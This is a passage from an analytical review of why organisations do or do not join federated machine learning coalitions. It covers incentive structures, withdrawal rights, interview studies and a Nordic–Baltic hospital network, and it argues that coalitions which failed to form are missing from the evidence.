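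Organisations with different kinds of data are also less likely to compete, so they have less reason to refuse to work together. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Know Your Data to Harness Federated Machine Learning* describes a large bank that used a telecommunications company's data to improve the accuracy of its loan default predictions by about 10%. The bank gains a better loan model, but the telecommunications company may need a fee or some other reward. Because phone records and loan records are not comparable, the two companies can't settle what is fair by contributing equal numbers of records. They have more need than companies with similar data to work out what each contribution is worth.

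The third situation is work for the public good. An interviewee in finance expected interests to align better there than in projects meant to make money, but hospitals may still need persuading. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Data Sharing Related to Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a Thai case study, an academic expert thought public and private healthcare facilities were unlikely to share data with each other. Incentives for hospitals were among the changes interviewees suggested most often, and one proposed government funding and tax relief for private organisations that share data for the public good. The Thai interviews were about data sharing in general, which exposes more information than federated learning does.

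Müller and Bodendorf's review also links incentives to the relationship between the members:

| Relationship | Incentive to take part |
|---|---|
| Units of one company | Lower cost of developing AI |
| A company and its customers | Payments to customers, such as discounts, in proportion to their contribution |
| Companies in a supply chain | A more efficient and resilient supply chain |
| Competitors | Better models for members that contribute more |

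In all 14 papers, researchers simulated the training on a single server, so the table shows what they think would motivate organisations. Its last row conflicts with Kuo and colleagues' finding that real coalitions give everyone the same model.

### Taking back a contribution

Three of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees, two researchers and a platform representative, wanted members to be able to withdraw their contribution from a finished model. One of the researchers said it was hard to decide once and for all which data to include, and that a right to withdraw would let more organisations take part.

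Nobody can simply subtract a member's updates after ordinary training, so Kuo and colleagues suggest merging models in a single round. All members start from the same model and train it separately, and the coordinator averages their changes. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.0, and three members with equal weights change it by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3. The average change is +0.2, so the merged value is 1.2. If the third member leaves, the coordinator averages the other two changes and gets 1.45, without retraining.

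The merged model may be less accurate because the members can't build on each other's progress during training. The remaining members would also have to delete their copies of the old model.

A right for departing members to take their past contributions with them would make joining less risky, but it would also make a threat to leave more serious. The other members might then have to offer better terms to whoever made the threat. None of the three interviewees who raised the idea worked for an organisation that owns data, so it is unclear how much members want this right.

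### Other interviews and a Nordic–Baltic network

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich had published interviews with cross-silo practitioners before Kuo and colleagues, who knew of no earlier ones. For *Unlocking the Potential of Collaborative AI*, Müller, Zahn and Matthes (2023) reviewed 19 publications on business partnerships, held a group discussion with five people and interviewed five others. All five interviewees brought up who owns the model and who is responsible for it. Four mentioned the division of revenue and costs, and four mentioned the structure of the collaboration, especially whether one member dominates it. Two mentioned the need to be able to recall a model from members and customers.

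The sample was narrow. Everyone in the group discussion worked for the same company, and three of the five interviewees worked for a large German software firm.

The same researchers then interviewed 13 experts from seven organisations for *Revealing the Impacting Factors for the Adoption of Federated Machine Learning* (2024). Tobias Müller (2024), in *Guiding the Practical Adoption of Federated Machine Learning in Organizations*, reports how many experts mentioned each factor:

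| Factor | Experts who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Managing the collaboration, including finding partners, incentives and withdrawal | 13 |
| Support from management | 8 |
| Clear law | 8 |
| Intellectual property | 5 |
| Joint creation and ownership of the model | 3 |
| Approval from competition authorities | 1 |

Only three of the 13 experts mentioned joint ownership, although all five interviewees in the earlier study had raised it. That study asked specifically about business models, so the counts probably depend on the questions as well as on what matters to organisations. Seven of the 13 worked for one large software company. The others came from software firms, start-ups and research centres, and none came from a hospital, bank or drug company.

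Peltonen and Chomutare (2026) took part in a project in which nine institutions from five Nordic and Baltic countries spent three years building a federated network for hospital records. In their commentary, *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, they report that configuring firewalls took weeks and that agreeing on a common model and a code of conduct took months. They conclude that trust and governance matter more than algorithms. *From Pilots to Production* (2026), which draws on experience at US national laboratories, also attributes stalled federations to contracting and incentives rather than computing.

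Views of the same project also differed by profession within the Nordic–Baltic network. Clinicians saw it as a way to reach more patients, lawyers as a way to distribute liability, and administrators as a cost and a compliance problem. A game-theory model that gives each hospital a single payoff leaves out the bargaining among these groups.

Peltonen and Chomutare think members should be able to contribute different amounts, and they propose three tiers: full partners with data, computing power and every kind of expertise; contributing partners with some of these; and specialists that supply one particular skill, dataset or piece of infrastructure. This would let in organisations that a rule of equal contributions excludes. But the members would still have to negotiate what each tier receives, and Peltonen and Chomutare say that nobody has settled who owns a model trained across several countries.

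### The coalitions that never formed

The interviews are better evidence of how existing coalitions work than of why organisations join or refuse. Kuo and colleagues did not draw a random sample, and they acknowledge that their view is mostly American and centred on healthcare and finance. Only four of the 21 interviewees worked for data owners. The paper quotes just two of these four, both in finance, and one of the two had never tried to match data fields with an outside organisation.

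Much of the evidence about members' motives comes from platform operators. They may have seen many negotiations, but they know their customers' reasons only second-hand and have a commercial interest in stressing the need for a coordinator. Data owners' own explanations may be incomplete too. For example, a manager may call a small partner's gain unfair because that sounds better than admitting they fear competition.

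The finding that nobody uses incentive methods may also be misleading, because the coalitions that need these methods may never form, leaving nobody to interview about them. Suppose 20 groups of organisations consider training together. Six groups of similar-sized organisations succeed without payments, and 14 groups fail, four of them because their members can't agree on how to share the gain. Researchers who interviewed only the six could conclude that payment rules are unnecessary, even though a good rule might have raised the number of coalitions to ten.

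Some evidence fits the hypothesis. Four of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees were interested in a marketplace where data owners could set their own prices, which suggests a demand for payments that existing coalitions don't meet. The Thai interviewees, who were discussing data that organisations often don't share, also asked for incentives.

Other evidence points to different causes. One researcher told Kuo and colleagues that a project had failed because the researchers wanted a product more than the company did. Dividing the gain better would not have helped. TuneLab shows that very unequal partners can work together under a simple minimum contribution, at least when one company dominates. Some organisations need only a simple incentive. A platform representative had little trouble recruiting members whom a research programme paid to take part.

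There are also few working coalitions to study. Fraunhofer ISI's *Is the future of AI really federated?* (2025) reports that the software works but that large, convincing uses are rare. Peltonen and Chomutare cite a review of 612 healthcare studies in which only 5.2%, or about 32, involved real clinical use.

Two studies have asked a wider range of companies about federated learning. *Federated Learning Solution Blueprints for Use Cases Surveyed in Austrian Industries* (Blumauer-Hiessl, Fessl and colleagues, 2024) reports 13 interviews at 11 companies about their problems and attitudes to the method. For *Is Federated Learning Ready for Business?* (2025), Kristina Müller interviewed decision-makers in traditional industries, then had companies specialising in federated learning rate the importance and difficulty of the factors the decision-makers had named. Both studies concern adoption in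 general. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to find organisations that had negotiated over a particular coalition and walked away, and ask whether a different division of the gain would have changed their minds.
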